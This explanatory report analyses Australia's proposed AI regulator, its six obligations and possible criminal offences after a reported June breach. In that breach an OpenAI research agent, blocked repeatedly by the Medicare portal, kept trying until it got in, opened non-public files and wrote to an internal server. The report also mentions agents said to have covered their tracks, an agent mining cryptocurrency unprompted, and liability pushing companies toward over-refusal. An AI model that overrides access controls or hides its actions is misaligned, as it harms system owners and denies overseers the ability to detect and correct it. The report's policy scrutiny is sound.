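Compliance should be fairly cheap where a company can reuse documents it prepares for California and Europe, such as a safety framework or a risk assessment. Incident reporting could cost much more. OpenAI's search for other breaches covers almost a year of tests, and a duty to report every instance of misaligned behaviour would require companies to keep doing searches like that permanently. The cost therefore depends mainly on the government's threshold for reporting. Companies would presumably pass some of it on to customers, but the amount per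 customer ought to be small for businesses with worldwide sales.

Duplication is a better objection, because a single incident could require three reports, each with its own deadline and definitions, while the same engineers are trying to contain it. OpenAI made this argument in August 2025, when it asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the US federal government. Australia could similarly accept frameworks and risk assessments written for other regulators, but it would still need companies to notify it of incidents directly, which is the main thing it wants from the law.

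Companies might also release new models later in Australia, or not at all. In 2024, Meta said it would withhold from Europe a model that could handle images because it found the regulatory environment there too unpredictable. Australia is a much smaller market, so it has less bargaining power. But the government has proposed a right to evaluate models and has not said that companies must wait for the results before releasing a model. If it required them to wait, the AI Safety Institute's small budget would be a serious bottleneck.

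Delay would also harm security. According to Stanciuc, Burke said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. White reported that Burke also wants Australian organisations to use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. They would be worse at this if they had to use last year's models. A company that stayed out of the Australian market could still run an experiment whose agent ended up on an Australian website. It might not have to notify Australia, since the obligations would apply only to companies that want to operate there.

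The available evidence suggests that safety rules are not the main worry for investment. In December 2025, OpenAI launched a programme to support AI infrastructure and skills in Australia, its first such national partnership in the Asia-Pacific region (OpenAI, 2025). The Straits Times reported on the day of the announcement that the company was involved in building a huge data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. OpenAI made those plans before the government proposed the six obligations, so they show that it wanted to be in Australia but not what it would accept to stay.

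People in the industry tend to cite copyright as an obstacle. Jeffrey Bleich, Anthropic's special envoy, told the committee in October that it would be "technically impossible" to get agreements for all the content used to train a model. He also said the company had discussed what this would mean for its capacity to operate in Australia. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the new standards would help security, but called copyright licensing the first and main barrier to training models in the country.

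Arabia also argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain by attracting the computing power used for training. The argument has some merit, because a regulator has more power over computers and staff inside its own borders, but "only" seems too strong. Australia can also impose penalties on companies that sell in its market, much as the EU does with American companies that train their models elsewhere.

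### Do large companies welcome rules they already meet?

A cynical explanation for the mild response is that supporting the rules requires little change from the companies and earns them goodwill, which they need. OpenAI has backed a reporting duty that it says it now follows anyway, and the other obligations resemble things it already does for California and Europe. Pearlman cites an August survey by JWS Research, from before the breach became public, in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity. Rules can also protect large companies from competition, since a new rival has to pay for the same compliance work out of much smaller revenue.

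Two Australian observers have voiced similar doubts. Des Viranna of Altis Consulting, in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, said OpenAI's commitments were welcome but "came after the event and only when a parliament asked for them". He is right about the first part but a little unfair on the second, because OpenAI had published its apology and promised changes a week before the hearing. Carly Kind, the Australian Privacy Commissioner, was speaking about AI companies in general. White reports her concern that firms calling for more regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already" and have largely ignored how existing cyber security rules apply to them. If so, a company can look responsible by supporting a future law while neglecting its present duties.

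A rule can still be worth having even if companies already claim to follow it. OpenAI had a published safety framework in June, but the government still waited twelve weeks to hear about the breach. A legal duty would let a regulator enforce the promise of immediate notice, even after the embarrassment has faded and the executives who made the promise have left. The concern about competition is also weaker than it would be for an economy-wide law, because the plan does not apply to start-ups that build on somebody else's model.

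The companies also don't yet do everything on the list. Reporting misaligned behaviour that has harmed nobody would be new to them, and outside evaluation of models they use only internally might be too. OpenAI has offered to help draft the legislation, which gives it a chance to narrow both requirements. If it argues for reporting only incidents like the one in June, cynics will have some reason to call its support self-interested. That charge would be much harder to make if OpenAI backed a wider reporting duty with a short deadline and real penalties.

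## The argument that the plan expands surveillance and censorship

The harshest criticism of the plan has come from outside the industry. On 14 November 2026, four days after the announcement, Cindy Harper argued on the website Reclaim The Net that the government was using a small incident to expand surveillance and censorship. The site publishes news and commentary, and campaigns for free speech and privacy online. It opposes digital ID, online age checks and government pressure on platforms to remove lawful posts.

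### Harper's argument

Put as strongly as possible, the argument has six steps:

1. The June breach was small and the agent took no personal data. This matches what the government has said.
2. The government rushed its response. The dates are on the record, but "rushed" is Harper's judgement.
3. Key terms, such as "harmful conduct" and "reasonable steps", have no definition. This is correct as a description of the published recommendations.
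4. If companies are liable for what their models do, they have a reason to restrict what users can do with them. This is an inference about incentives.
5. Closer cooperation and data sharing will join the government and the large AI companies together. The government has announced the cooperation, but the claim about where it leads is a prediction.
6. The state therefore gains powers that it can later widen. This is also a prediction.

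The claim that the plan expands surveillance and censorship depends on the inference and the predictions, because a small breach, a hurried response and vague wording could produce a bad law that is not a censorship law.

### What the documents support

Harper and the government mostly agree about the breach, though the agent did open non-public files and write to an internal server. Bot Mutiny reports that Albanese said the breach's small effect on privacy "doesn't mean that it wasn't a serious issue".

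The complaint about haste has some basis. The review took less than seven weeks, and the government announced the regulator without waiting for the parliamentary committee's final report, which was due on 30 November. But the government had promised AI legislation in July, before it knew about the breach, so the complaint applies more to the frontier obligations, the regulator and the possible offences than to the wider plan. The bill is not due until 2027, which leaves time for consultation.

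Recommendation 8 does use both phrases without defining them, but it is only a request for options, which the Attorney-General's Department would consider in consultation with the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs and other agencies. It is too early to expect full definitions. The proposed failure-to-prevent offence would apply to the company that developed a model, so it would not directly make anything a user says illegal. Harper's objection will be much more serious if the bill uses the same phrases without defining them.

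Harper acknowledges that the government has not published the full review. This helps the argument, because a government that wants new powers ought to show why it needs them. But without the findings, Harper cannot know whether officials found something that would justify a strong response, such as serious weaknesses in other government systems. Harper can fairly say only that the government has not made its case in public. There may be good reasons to withhold some of the report, since details of how an agent got in could help the next intruder, but the government could still publish a version without those details.

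### How liability could lead to restrictions on users

The step from liability to censorship is the most interesting part of the argument because it doesn't require anyone in government to want censorship.

A company earns very little from answering a single request, but it could face large penalties if the answer led to harm. If an answer brings in one cent and a harmful result would cost the company $10 million in penalties, the company would lose money on average by answering any request with more than a one in a billion chance of causing the harm. Nearly everyone it refused would be doing nothing wrong. Legal scholars call it collateral censorship when a government makes an intermediary liable and the intermediary silences people to protect itself.

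This has happened before. In 2018 the US Congress passed a law that made websites more liable for users' advertisements for prostitution and sex trafficking. Within days Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its whole American personals section, including the parts people used for ordinary dating.

The Australian writer Chugg (2026) makes a similar argument about the separate Digital Duty of Care bill in *Censorship by Proxy*. Anika Wells, the communications minister, says the bill is about what platforms do and not about what people say. Chugg replies that this distinction "describes how censorship can be outsourced". Ministers could likewise defend the AI regulator by saying that it would regulate models and not speech, and Harper could give Chugg's answer. But that answer fits the Digital Duty of Care bill better, because the bill deals with online services' duties to their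 users, whereas the AI plan began with a company's internal experiment.

How far companies would go depends on the kind of liability. If a company were liable for every harm, it would have the incentive in the one-cent example. If it were liable only when it failed to take reasonable steps, it would have less reason to refuse every doubtful request. The missing definitions therefore matter to Harper's case, because a company that cannot tell what counts as reasonable will probably err on the side of refusing. Competition gives companies a reason to refuse less, because people stop using chatbots that refuse too much.

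The June breach did not involve a customer. To prevent a repeat, the company would mostly have to restrict and monitor its own agents, which would take nothing away from ChatGPT users. Harper's concern is more realistic where a customer directs an agent and the company has to read the instructions to judge whether they are suspicious. A duty to prevent harm could then become a reason to monitor users as well as to refuse their requests.

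### Cooperation with companies and the growth of powers

The government and the AI companies are getting closer, as OpenAI offers help and the government seeks investment. It is reasonable to wonder how hard a regulator will press companies that the rest of the government is courting, but that worry is more about weak regulation than surveillance.

It is less clear what the data sharing would involve. The duties to notify the government of incidents and to allow independent evaluation do not themselves require companies to hand over users' conversations, but an incident notice could include some if a user's instructions had caused the incident. The review suggests protections modelled on the Limited Use rules, but these would mainly help the company that filed the notice and would not necessarily protect a customer whose instructions were in it.

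Australian history gives some support to the prediction that powers will grow. In 2015 Parliament required telecommunications companies to keep records of their customers' calls and messages for two years, and limited access under that scheme to about twenty law enforcement and security agencies. Dozens of other bodies, including local councils, continued to get records under other laws. The eSafety Commissioner also began in 2015, with a remit limited to children. Parliament has since openly passed laws extending that remit to serious online abuse of adults. The telephone records case is more worrying because access spread by a route most people had not noticed.

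The sixth obligation, on updated standards and rules, probably deserves the closest scrutiny from critics of the AI plan. Depending on how the government drafts it, a minister or the regulator might be able to add requirements without a new Act. Either house of Parliament can usually strike down regulations, but a bill can exempt some kinds of rules from that check. SBS quotes Albanese as saying in July that he did not aim "to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk". A law that leaves out the details leaves somebody else to fill them in, even if the approach sounds restrained.

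### Digital rights groups that wanted more regulation

Many digital rights campaigners have made the opposite complaint about the government. In December 2025, when the government chose to rely on existing laws instead of passing a dedicated AI law, two Australian digital rights groups accused it of giving in to business.

According to Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025), the National AI Plan "folds to Big Tech" and lets companies train AI on public and private data with no guardrails. The group welcomed the plan's support for more powerful regulators, privacy reform and worker involvement, but described these as aspirations rather than concrete commitments. It wanted separate legislation for AI. The group objected to the misuse of private data as strongly as any writer on Reclaim The Net, but it directed its objection at companies and saw stronger regulators as an improvement.

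Electronic Frontiers Australia condemned the decision to abandon a standalone law that would have set rules in advance. Its chair, John Pane, compared the government's approach with the "light touch" privacy principles that Australia introduced for private companies in 2000. He called those principles an abject failure and blamed poor design, fearmongering by business, and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

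IT Brief Australia's *Australia's AI plan criticised for business focus over safety & rights* (2025) gives the group's reasons in more detail. Existing laws mostly allow enforcement only after somebody has been hurt, while AI can cause harm quickly, on a large scale and sometimes without anyone noticing. Much of the work would fall to bodies such as the privacy regulator, which was already short of resources. Pane said the new AI Safety Institute was "starting to look like a lame duck". The group wanted an Australian law modelled on the European Union's AI Act, with:

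- mandatory risk assessments for AI in areas such as healthcare, law enforcement and finance;
- defined high-risk and prohibited uses, covering practices such as inferring people's emotions, sorting them by biometric data and exploiting their vulnerabilities;
- clear accountability for the organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it.

Neither group appears to have published a response to the November plan. In July, Digital Rights Watch's chair, Lizzie O'Shea, backed the new Office of AI but raised a concern about fast-tracking, according to SBS. The plan partly meets the groups' 2025 requests. It would create binding duties that apply before any harm occurs, but it would not ban any uses of AI or place duties on police forces, hospitals or banks that use it.

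They might still object to parts of it. Both groups opposed the 2018 law that lets Australian agencies order technology companies to help them access encrypted messages, and they could well be uneasy about police and Home Affairs officials helping to shape a new offence for AI companies.

### Fear of the state and fear of companies

The disagreement is largely about whose power is more dangerous. People who mainly fear the state point out that only a government can imprison someone or make rules nobody can escape, whereas an unhappy customer can switch to another company. They want the government to have few, tightly defined powers supervised by courts, and they see leaving AI unregulated as the safer default. People who mainly fear companies answer that a handful of firms already hold records of private conversations with millions of people and decide what their models will discuss, so without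 a law the companies make the rules.

The two groups can therefore interpret the same power differently. If an independent expert could test OpenAI's models, people worried about the state might see an official gaining access to a system used for private matters, while people worried about companies would see the first outsider able to check OpenAI's claims about its products.

They disagree about liability in a similar way. Bot Mutiny reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". Harper thinks liability will lead companies to restrict their users. Both could be right, because a penalty that leads OpenAI to improve its security may also lead it to refuse more requests. To improve security without causing many more refusals, the bill would have to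 be specific about the precautions it requires.

Electronic Frontiers Australia and free-speech campaigners would disagree most about content. Electronic Frontiers Australia wanted legal protections, including some to stem misinformation and disinformation, to support its proposed AI Act. Free-speech campaigners generally oppose such laws because someone in authority has to decide what is false. None of the November plan's six obligations mentions misinformation, so the plan avoids this dispute for now.

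The two sides have the most in common on privacy. Governments can demand the data companies collect about their users, so limits on collection protect people from both. Electronic Frontiers Australia asked for legal safeguards against "intrusive surveillance based data extraction", which someone who shares Harper's fears could easily support.

The six obligations also omit rights against automated decisions. Pearls and Irritations' *Australia’s new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* criticised the July announcement for giving people no right to know when an automated system had made a decision about them, no process for contesting it and no guarantee that a human would stay meaningfully involved. Such rights would have helped the welfare recipients caught up in Robodebt, who needed protection from their own government, and they would be just as useful against a bank or an insurer.

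## Whether the June breach justifies a new regulator

In calling the June breach a pretext, Harper assumes it was too small to justify the plan. The breach did little harm, but it looks more serious given what it suggests an agent can do outside its developer's control and how long the government went uninformed. Critics mostly point to the limited harm, while ministers point to the loss of control and the delay, so the two sides can agree on nearly all the facts and still disagree about the regulator.

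### Harm, loss of control and delay

The breach caused little harm, as far as anyone has established. Marles said the information was aggregated, meaning it consisted of totals, not individual people's records, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026). But the government has said much less about the three other systems the agent accessed or the files it wrote to the internal server, so the evidence of little harm is stronger for the Medicare portal than for the incident as a whole.

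Albanese accepts that the direct effects were minor, but argues that if an agent got into other places, "there might be more serious implications" (quoted in Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, which kept trying until it got in, although nobody had told it to. An agent that persistent could do far more damage in a hospital's systems than in a collection of spending statistics. Aviation authorities investigate near misses for a similar reason, since whether two aircraft collide often depends on luck.

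This argument relies on one incident, which is very weak evidence of how often such breaches happen. Better monitoring might be enough if the model broke into a system once in a million tasks, but if it did so once in a hundred, OpenAI should not have connected it to the internet at all. Only OpenAI is likely to know the rate, and it has not published it.

The delay is easier to assess because it depends on dates and not on what might have happened.

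| Period | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From access to discovery | 18 June to an unknown day in August | 44 to 74 days |
| From discovery to notice | That day in August to 10 September | 10 to 40 days |
| From notice to public disclosure | 10 to 24 September | 14 days |

The first two periods total 84 days whatever the discovery date, so a later discovery would mean that OpenAI was slower to notice the breach but quicker to report it. Whichever day in August it found out, OpenAI took longer to discover the breach than to report it.

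A duty to report a breach applies only once the breach is discovered. If Australia had copied the five-day limit in the European code for serious cyber security breaches, the government would have heard between 5 and 35 days sooner, but still at least 49 days after the breach. Even a report made immediately on discovery would have come 44 days after the breach.

The government was responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times. Daily checks explain at most one of the five days before the Australian Cyber Security Centre heard about the breach, though those days included a weekend.

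### The six obligations applied to the June breach

| Obligation | Would it have prevented the breach? | Would it have shortened the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | Possibly, if they restricted internal experiments | Probably, by weeks |
| Risk management | Possibly, but only if OpenAI had foreseen the problem | Probably not |
| Incident notification | No | Yes, by 5 to 35 days with a five-day limit |
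| Independent evaluation | Only if evaluators had tested the internal model | No |
| Published safety frameworks | No | No |
| Updated rules | No | No |

Security controls are the most promising because they could have addressed both the breach and the long delay in discovering it. Software can look for a series of refusals from a government website. With the monitoring OpenAI has since added, staff might have stepped in before the agent got around the blocks, or at least learned of the breach that week. The obligation would achieve this only if the detailed rules covered experiments in a company's own offices, which for OpenAI are mostly in the United States.

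It is more doubtful that a risk management duty would have helped. California already required large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and the breach happened anyway. An Australian duty could cover lesser risks, but a company would have listed the risk of its research agent breaking into a website only if it had foreseen it, and it would still have needed the security controls to prevent it.

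Independent evaluation would have helped only if it covered internal models, and the AI Safety Institute could hardly examine every experimental version of each model. OpenAI already had a published safety framework, so a duty to publish one would have made no difference. The obligation to follow updated rules could not have helped in June, but it would help afterwards, because the regulator could require other companies to apply the lessons of one company's accident.

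The breach is therefore a good argument for two of the six obligations, those on security controls and incident notification. The government can defend the other four as protection against other dangers from advanced AI, but it needs other evidence for them. The case for an enforcement body is stronger than two out of six, because in June OpenAI held nearly all the evidence of what the agent had done, and a duty to monitor agents achieves little if nobody outside the company can check the monitoring.

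### Did the breach serve as a pretext?

The public record mostly suggests that the June breach was not a pretext, because ministers do not appear to have wanted a regulator like this one before they heard about it. In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) promised "ongoing review and adaptation of laws", much like the earlier National AI Plan. In May, Charlton said in a speech that the government had not set up a single AI regulator because the technology would be part of "every single part of our economy", according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026).

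Ministers promised standards legislation in July, before they knew about the breach, so Harper's argument fails against the plan as a whole. But the breach very likely widened the plan, since the regulator and the reporting duty appeared only later, within seven weeks of the public learning about it.

That supports critics who say the government overreacted, but it doesn't show that the breach was a pretext, because a government that changes its mind after an incident is reacting to it. Harper could reply that some officials already wanted these powers and that the breach made them politically possible. That may be true, but there is no public evidence of it.

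The change of mind was also smaller than it looks. In May, Charlton objected to having one regulator for a technology used everywhere, whereas the November plan covers only a few developers. Ministers had already been worried about this type of failure for some time. In a speech before OpenAI's notice, Charlton described misalignment as the most important of the new risks from frontier AI. His example was a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to chase points by hitting targets.

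Critics have better evidence for the complaint about haste. On 25 September, a day after Albanese disclosed the breach, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the laws planned for 2027 might make companies report security breaches. The Rapid Review, which was supposed to advise on reporting, had only just received its terms of reference. The government seems to have been leaning towards mandatory reporting before the review had considered it. But the idea may not have been new, since the terms of reference from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet mention that Australia was taking part in work on common international standards for reporting safety incidents.

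### Other incidents involving AI agents

A regulator would be harder to justify if the June breach was a one-off. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News called it the first breach of its kind. AFP's report in The Straits Times the same day placed it among a "string of hacking incidents" involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both could be right if the Associated Press meant the first time an agent acting on its own broke into a government website.

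The closest comparison is the hack of Hugging Face, also by OpenAI's agents. AFP's story also links to coverage of a report that rogue OpenAI agents covered their tracks after hacking government websites. If the agent on the Medicare portal did this, it would help explain why OpenAI took so long to notice.

Other companies have disclosed incidents that resemble the June breach in some respects. Around the end of 2025, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent they were training had begun mining cryptocurrency on their computers without instructions. Network security alarms alerted them, which supports the idea that monitoring can catch such behaviour early. In November 2025, Anthropic said that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. People chose those targets,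 so this was misuse rather than an agent exceeding its instructions. Security controls on frontier models might help with both problems, but a duty to report misaligned behaviour would not obviously cover misuse.

The June breach was therefore not isolated, though nobody outside the companies can say how common such incidents are. In most known cases, a company found the incident and chose to disclose it, or a victim noticed it. Anthropic's assurance to Parliament covered only Australian government websites. This lack of information is a fair argument for compulsory reporting, since governments will otherwise keep basing policy on whichever cases become public.

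### Narrower remedies

A law that only required companies to report incidents would be cheap and quick to draft, and OpenAI has said it would support one. It would have addressed the slow notice in September, but it would not have shortened the 44 days or more before OpenAI noticed the breach. Parliament could add a duty to monitor agents that have access to the internet. Somebody would then have to check that companies complied, which would bring the law close to needing a regulator.

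Better security for government websites works against any intruder, including human hackers and agents from companies that ignore Australian law. In June 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber security incidents were only "partly effective". GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that the agency was not well placed to keep operating or recover after a major breach. According to the ANAO, Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations. The audit focused more on responding to incidents than on preventing them, so it does not show how the agent got in, but it makes the slow handling of OpenAI's email less surprising.

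The government has also given its own agencies much the same advice that critics might give. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, part of the security rules for federal agencies, warns that frontier AI will create a "vulnerability storm" by making old systems and known flaws more dangerous. It recommends that agencies fix security basics they have neglected for years, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reported that the government sped up its plans to retire vulnerable systems after the breach. In October the government had to take several websites offline for urgent repairs because foreign researchers using AI had found flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age.

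These security improvements are worth making whether or not there is a regulator, but they protect only the government. An agent that cannot get into a federal website may try a university or a private company, and better security would not make OpenAI tell anyone what its agent had done.

The government could also give new powers to existing agencies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre already warns organisations about misaligned AI in *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, and it has the technical staff to investigate a break-in. But companies tend to be franker with an agency that helps them than with one that can fine them, so the centre would risk losing that frankness if it became the enforcer.

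The AI Safety Institute is a more natural candidate because it will do the testing anyway. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked about the people needed to carry out the plan: "Where are those people in the plan?" The question is a good one because few people in Australia can evaluate a frontier model, and a separate regulator would compete with the institute for them. But the institute is part of the industry department, whose minister is also trying to attract AI investment. A small regulator that had its own legal powers but borrowed the institute's technical staff would avoid most of the duplication and keep enforcement somewhat independent of that minister. The plan is compatible with this, but the government has not committed to it.

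### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence is probably in the unpublished part of the Rapid Review. The review's terms of reference covered whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement powers were sufficient. If officials found that an existing agency could have forced OpenAI to report the breach promptly, the case for a new regulator would be much weaker. If they found a gap, the government would strengthen its case by describing it.

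The review's findings on the government's own defences matter nearly as much. According to Information Age, Marles said the review had found Australia's existing cyber defences to be very good. Pearlman (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that the breach had exposed a series of gaps in them. If Marles is right, an experimental agent got past good defences, which is alarming and strengthens the case for controlling agents at their source. If the agent got in through a gap that the government should have closed years ago, fixing old systems deserves more attention and money. Albanese suggested that the government was withholding the report for national security reasons. That could justify removing technical details, but Marles has already described the report's most flattering conclusion, so the government ought to be able to summarise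 the others.

OpenAI holds the rest of the evidence. The exact date in August would show how much of the delay a reporting law could have removed. The company's search of its tests back to November 2025 could show how often its agents break into things, if it also says how many tests it searched. A handful of cases among millions of tests would favour a reporting law and better monitoring. Dozens of cases that OpenAI had missed at the time would be a strong argument for outside inspection.

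## What the proposed criminal offences would cover

The Rapid Review's findings on Australia's existing offences remain unpublished, and press reports have mostly given each lawyer's views only a sentence or two. Blaine Hattie of Sutton Laurence King Lawyers discussed the current law in September, before there was a plan. Michael Duffy of Monash University and Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney commented on the proposed offences on 11 November, as did Avinash Singh of Astor Legal on 23 November.

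### Why the June breach may not have been a crime

A person who broke into the Medicare portal by hand would probably have committed a federal offence. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Hattie named the obvious candidate, unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, but could not say whether anyone had committed it. The offence is in section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, Australia's main federal criminal statute. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant:

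1. caused access to restricted data, or a change to it;
2. had no entitlement to do so;
3. intended to cause the access or change; and
4. knew that it was unauthorised.

Data is restricted only if the computer has a system, such as a password check, that controls access to it. The public files on the portal would not count, but the non-public ones might, since the portal repeatedly blocked the agent. The government has not said how it was blocked. The files were almost certainly restricted if the agent got past a login page, but may not have been if it guessed the address of an unlocked file. The files that the agent wrote to an internal server could count as a modification, because the Code's definition includes adding data.

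OpenAI could well have "caused" the access. The Code requires only that a defendant's conduct substantially contributed to the result, and OpenAI's researchers set the task and gave the agent its internet connection.

Intention is much harder to prove. Under the Code, people intend a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The researchers meant the agent to find a figure for spending on skin medicines. According to the company, nobody meant it to open non-public files. The prosecutor would also have to show that somebody knew at the time that the access was unauthorised, and knowledge gained later would not count. Information Age dates OpenAI's discovery of the breach to around 11 August, which is more exact than other accounts. That was 54 days after the breach in June and about 30 days before the company told the government.

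Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent has no legal personality, so in law it cannot intend or know anything. The prosecutor has to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the intention and knowledge. Hattie thought this would be very difficult where the operator neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did.

### How a company comes to have a state of mind

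Companies have no minds either, but the Criminal Code has rules for giving them one. It treats the acts of employees, officers and agents as the company's own when they act within their roles. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person who acts for somebody else, so software presumably doesn't qualify. The company then takes on the required intention or knowledge if it authorised or permitted the offence. The prosecutor can establish this by proving that:

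- the board or a senior manager took part in the offence or allowed it;
- the company had a culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the law in question; or
- the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey it.

The rules on culture were designed for companies whose directors deliberately stay ignorant, and prosecutors have rarely used them. One could argue that a company lacks a culture of obeying computer crime law if it gives experimental models internet access with weak safeguards and little monitoring. That argument has some chance, but OpenAI could point to its published safety framework, and a court might still want to identify a human who committed the underlying act.

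Toby Walsh, the AI researcher, told Information Age in September that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" because OpenAI could easily have prevented the hacks, if necessary by disconnecting the computer from the internet. This is an accusation of carelessness, which the unauthorised-access offence does not cover, however bad it is. Dana McKay of RMIT University came closer to the legal test. She said it was "a bit disingenuous" to call the behaviour misaligned, because developers program these models to overcome obstacles. If OpenAI's staff knew in June that the model would break through any block it met, a prosecutor could argue that they intended the result. Knowing that it might would not be enough. This would be easier to argue about a future breach, since OpenAI now knows what its agents did in June and July.

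The current offence also favours companies that ignore their agents over those that monitor them. If a researcher had seen the agent getting around the blocks and let it carry on, there would be some evidence of intention and knowledge. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, seemed to have this in mind on 10 November when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

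Even a conviction would have cost OpenAI little. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, which for a company converts into a fine of 600 penalty units, the standard units federal law uses to set fines. At $330 each, the value set in November 2024, that comes to $198,000.

Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". By November the Guardian was reporting that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A reporter asked Albanese whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. The Associated Press wrote that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. The uncertainty extends beyond Australia. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* describes how OpenAI's and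 Anthropic's models breached other companies during testing, and concludes that nobody is quite sure who is liable when no human told the agent to do it.

### The two ideas in the Rapid Review

Recommendation 8 is that officials consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", a failure-to-prevent offence, or both. The government has agreed only to consider these options and has not published a draft offence, so the lawyers' comments are based on a description of one or two sentences.

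The offence of egregious non-compliance would presumably apply to the worst breaches of the six obligations. "Egregious" is not one of the Criminal Code's standard fault elements, so a bill would have to define it as something like deliberate, reckless or repeated breach. Suppose a company's engineers find that an agent has broken into a hospital's systems, and a manager orders them to delete the logs and say nothing. Because the law would already contain a duty to report, the prosecutor would need to prove only what the manager knew and did. The June notice probably wouldn't qualify, because OpenAI did report the breach, though slowly and to the wrong mailbox.

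The failure-to-prevent offence is more novel because it is based on what a model does. According to the review's description, quoted in Information Age, it would apply where a model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company responsible for developing it does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. In *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), Singh says that no criminal offence now covers harm that an AI system causes "without human intent or negligence", and that the new offence is meant to fill this gap. Singh also questions whether criminal law is equipped to hold companies accountable for behaviour that may be unpredictable.

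Singh is right that there is a gap, but the proposed offence would fill only part of it. A company that took every reasonable step would commit no crime, even if its model did something terrible. The offence would mainly cover careless companies, which the current law on computer break-ins doesn't. Singh also speaks of holding "a company or individual" responsible, but the review's description mentions only the company. Parliament would have to go further than the review suggests to make the people in charge criminally liable, as Walsh wants.

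### The foreign bribery offence as a model

Australia already has an offence of this type, failing to prevent the bribery of a foreign public official, which took effect on 8 September 2024. Parliament created it because companies were escaping liability for foreign bribery when prosecutors could not show that anyone senior knew what a distant employee or middleman was doing.

Suppose an Australian mining company hires a consultant abroad, and the consultant pays an official to approve a permit. The prosecutor has to prove that the consultant was an associate of the company, bribed the official, and did so for the company's profit or gain. "Associate" covers employees, contractors, subsidiaries and others who perform services for the company. The prosecutor does not have to prove that any director knew about the bribe, and a court can convict the company even if the consultant has not been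 convicted.

The company's main defence is then to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had adequate procedures designed to prevent such bribes. The Act requires the government to publish guidance on the steps companies can take, and the Attorney-General's Department issued it shortly before the offence began. The guidance includes senior managers' responsibilities, risk assessment, checks on third parties, training and confidential reporting. Companies are supposed to scale their procedures to their risks. Following the guidance doesn't guarantee an acquittal, because a court decides what was adequate in each case.

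The maximum fine is 100,000 penalty units ($33 million at $330 each) or three times the benefit from the bribe, whichever is greater. If the court cannot work out the benefit, the second figure is 10% of the company's annual turnover instead.

| | Failing to prevent foreign bribery | AI offence as the review describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who could be guilty | A corporation | A company responsible for developing an AI model |
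| Who or what does the harm | An associate of the company | The model |
| Underlying wrong | Bribing a foreign public official, already a crime | "Harmful conduct", with no definition |
| Link to the company's interests | The bribe must be for its profit or gain | None mentioned |
| Precautions | The company must prove that it had adequate procedures | The company "fails to take reasonable steps" |
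| Official guidance | Required by law | None proposed so far |
| Maximum fine | $33 million or more | Not stated |

The AI proposal may be easier on companies than the bribery offence because of who has to prove what. Under the review's wording, failing to take reasonable steps is part of the crime. If the bill did the same, the prosecutor would normally have to prove that failure beyond reasonable doubt, using evidence that the company mostly holds. If the bill followed the bribery law instead, the company would have to prove that it had been careful. This choice could decide many cases, but Duffy, Santow and Singh do not address it in their public comments.

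A more serious problem is that "harmful conduct" is undefined. A mining company can look up what bribery is, but an AI developer cannot look up whether harmful conduct includes breaking into a computer, giving bad medical advice or losing a customer's money on the stock market.

### When other people adapt or misuse the model

A company chooses its consultants and can end their contracts, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know who uses it or what they have connected it to.

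An Australian software firm might adapt a frontier model to manage hospital appointments, and a hospital might give the resulting agent access to patients' records. If the agent then deleted thousands of those records, the developer might have trained the model badly, the software firm might have removed a step in which a person confirms deletions, and the hospital might have given the agent more access than it needed. A prosecutor would have to work out which of these mistakes mattered and whether the developer should have foreseen those made by the firm and the hospital.

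Duffy raised similar difficulties in Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. He welcomed the government's attempt to deal with potential harm from AI and thought that both criminal liability and civil remedies had a role, but he expected problems in "working out if harms were foreseeable" and in proving fault. Foreseeability is difficult because researchers already know in general terms that agents sometimes get around restrictions. Nearly every incident would be foreseeable if that general knowledge were enough, and almost none would be if the developer had to foresee the particular break-in. A sensible standard would be somewhere in between, perhaps based on whether the company's own tests had shown that type of behaviour.

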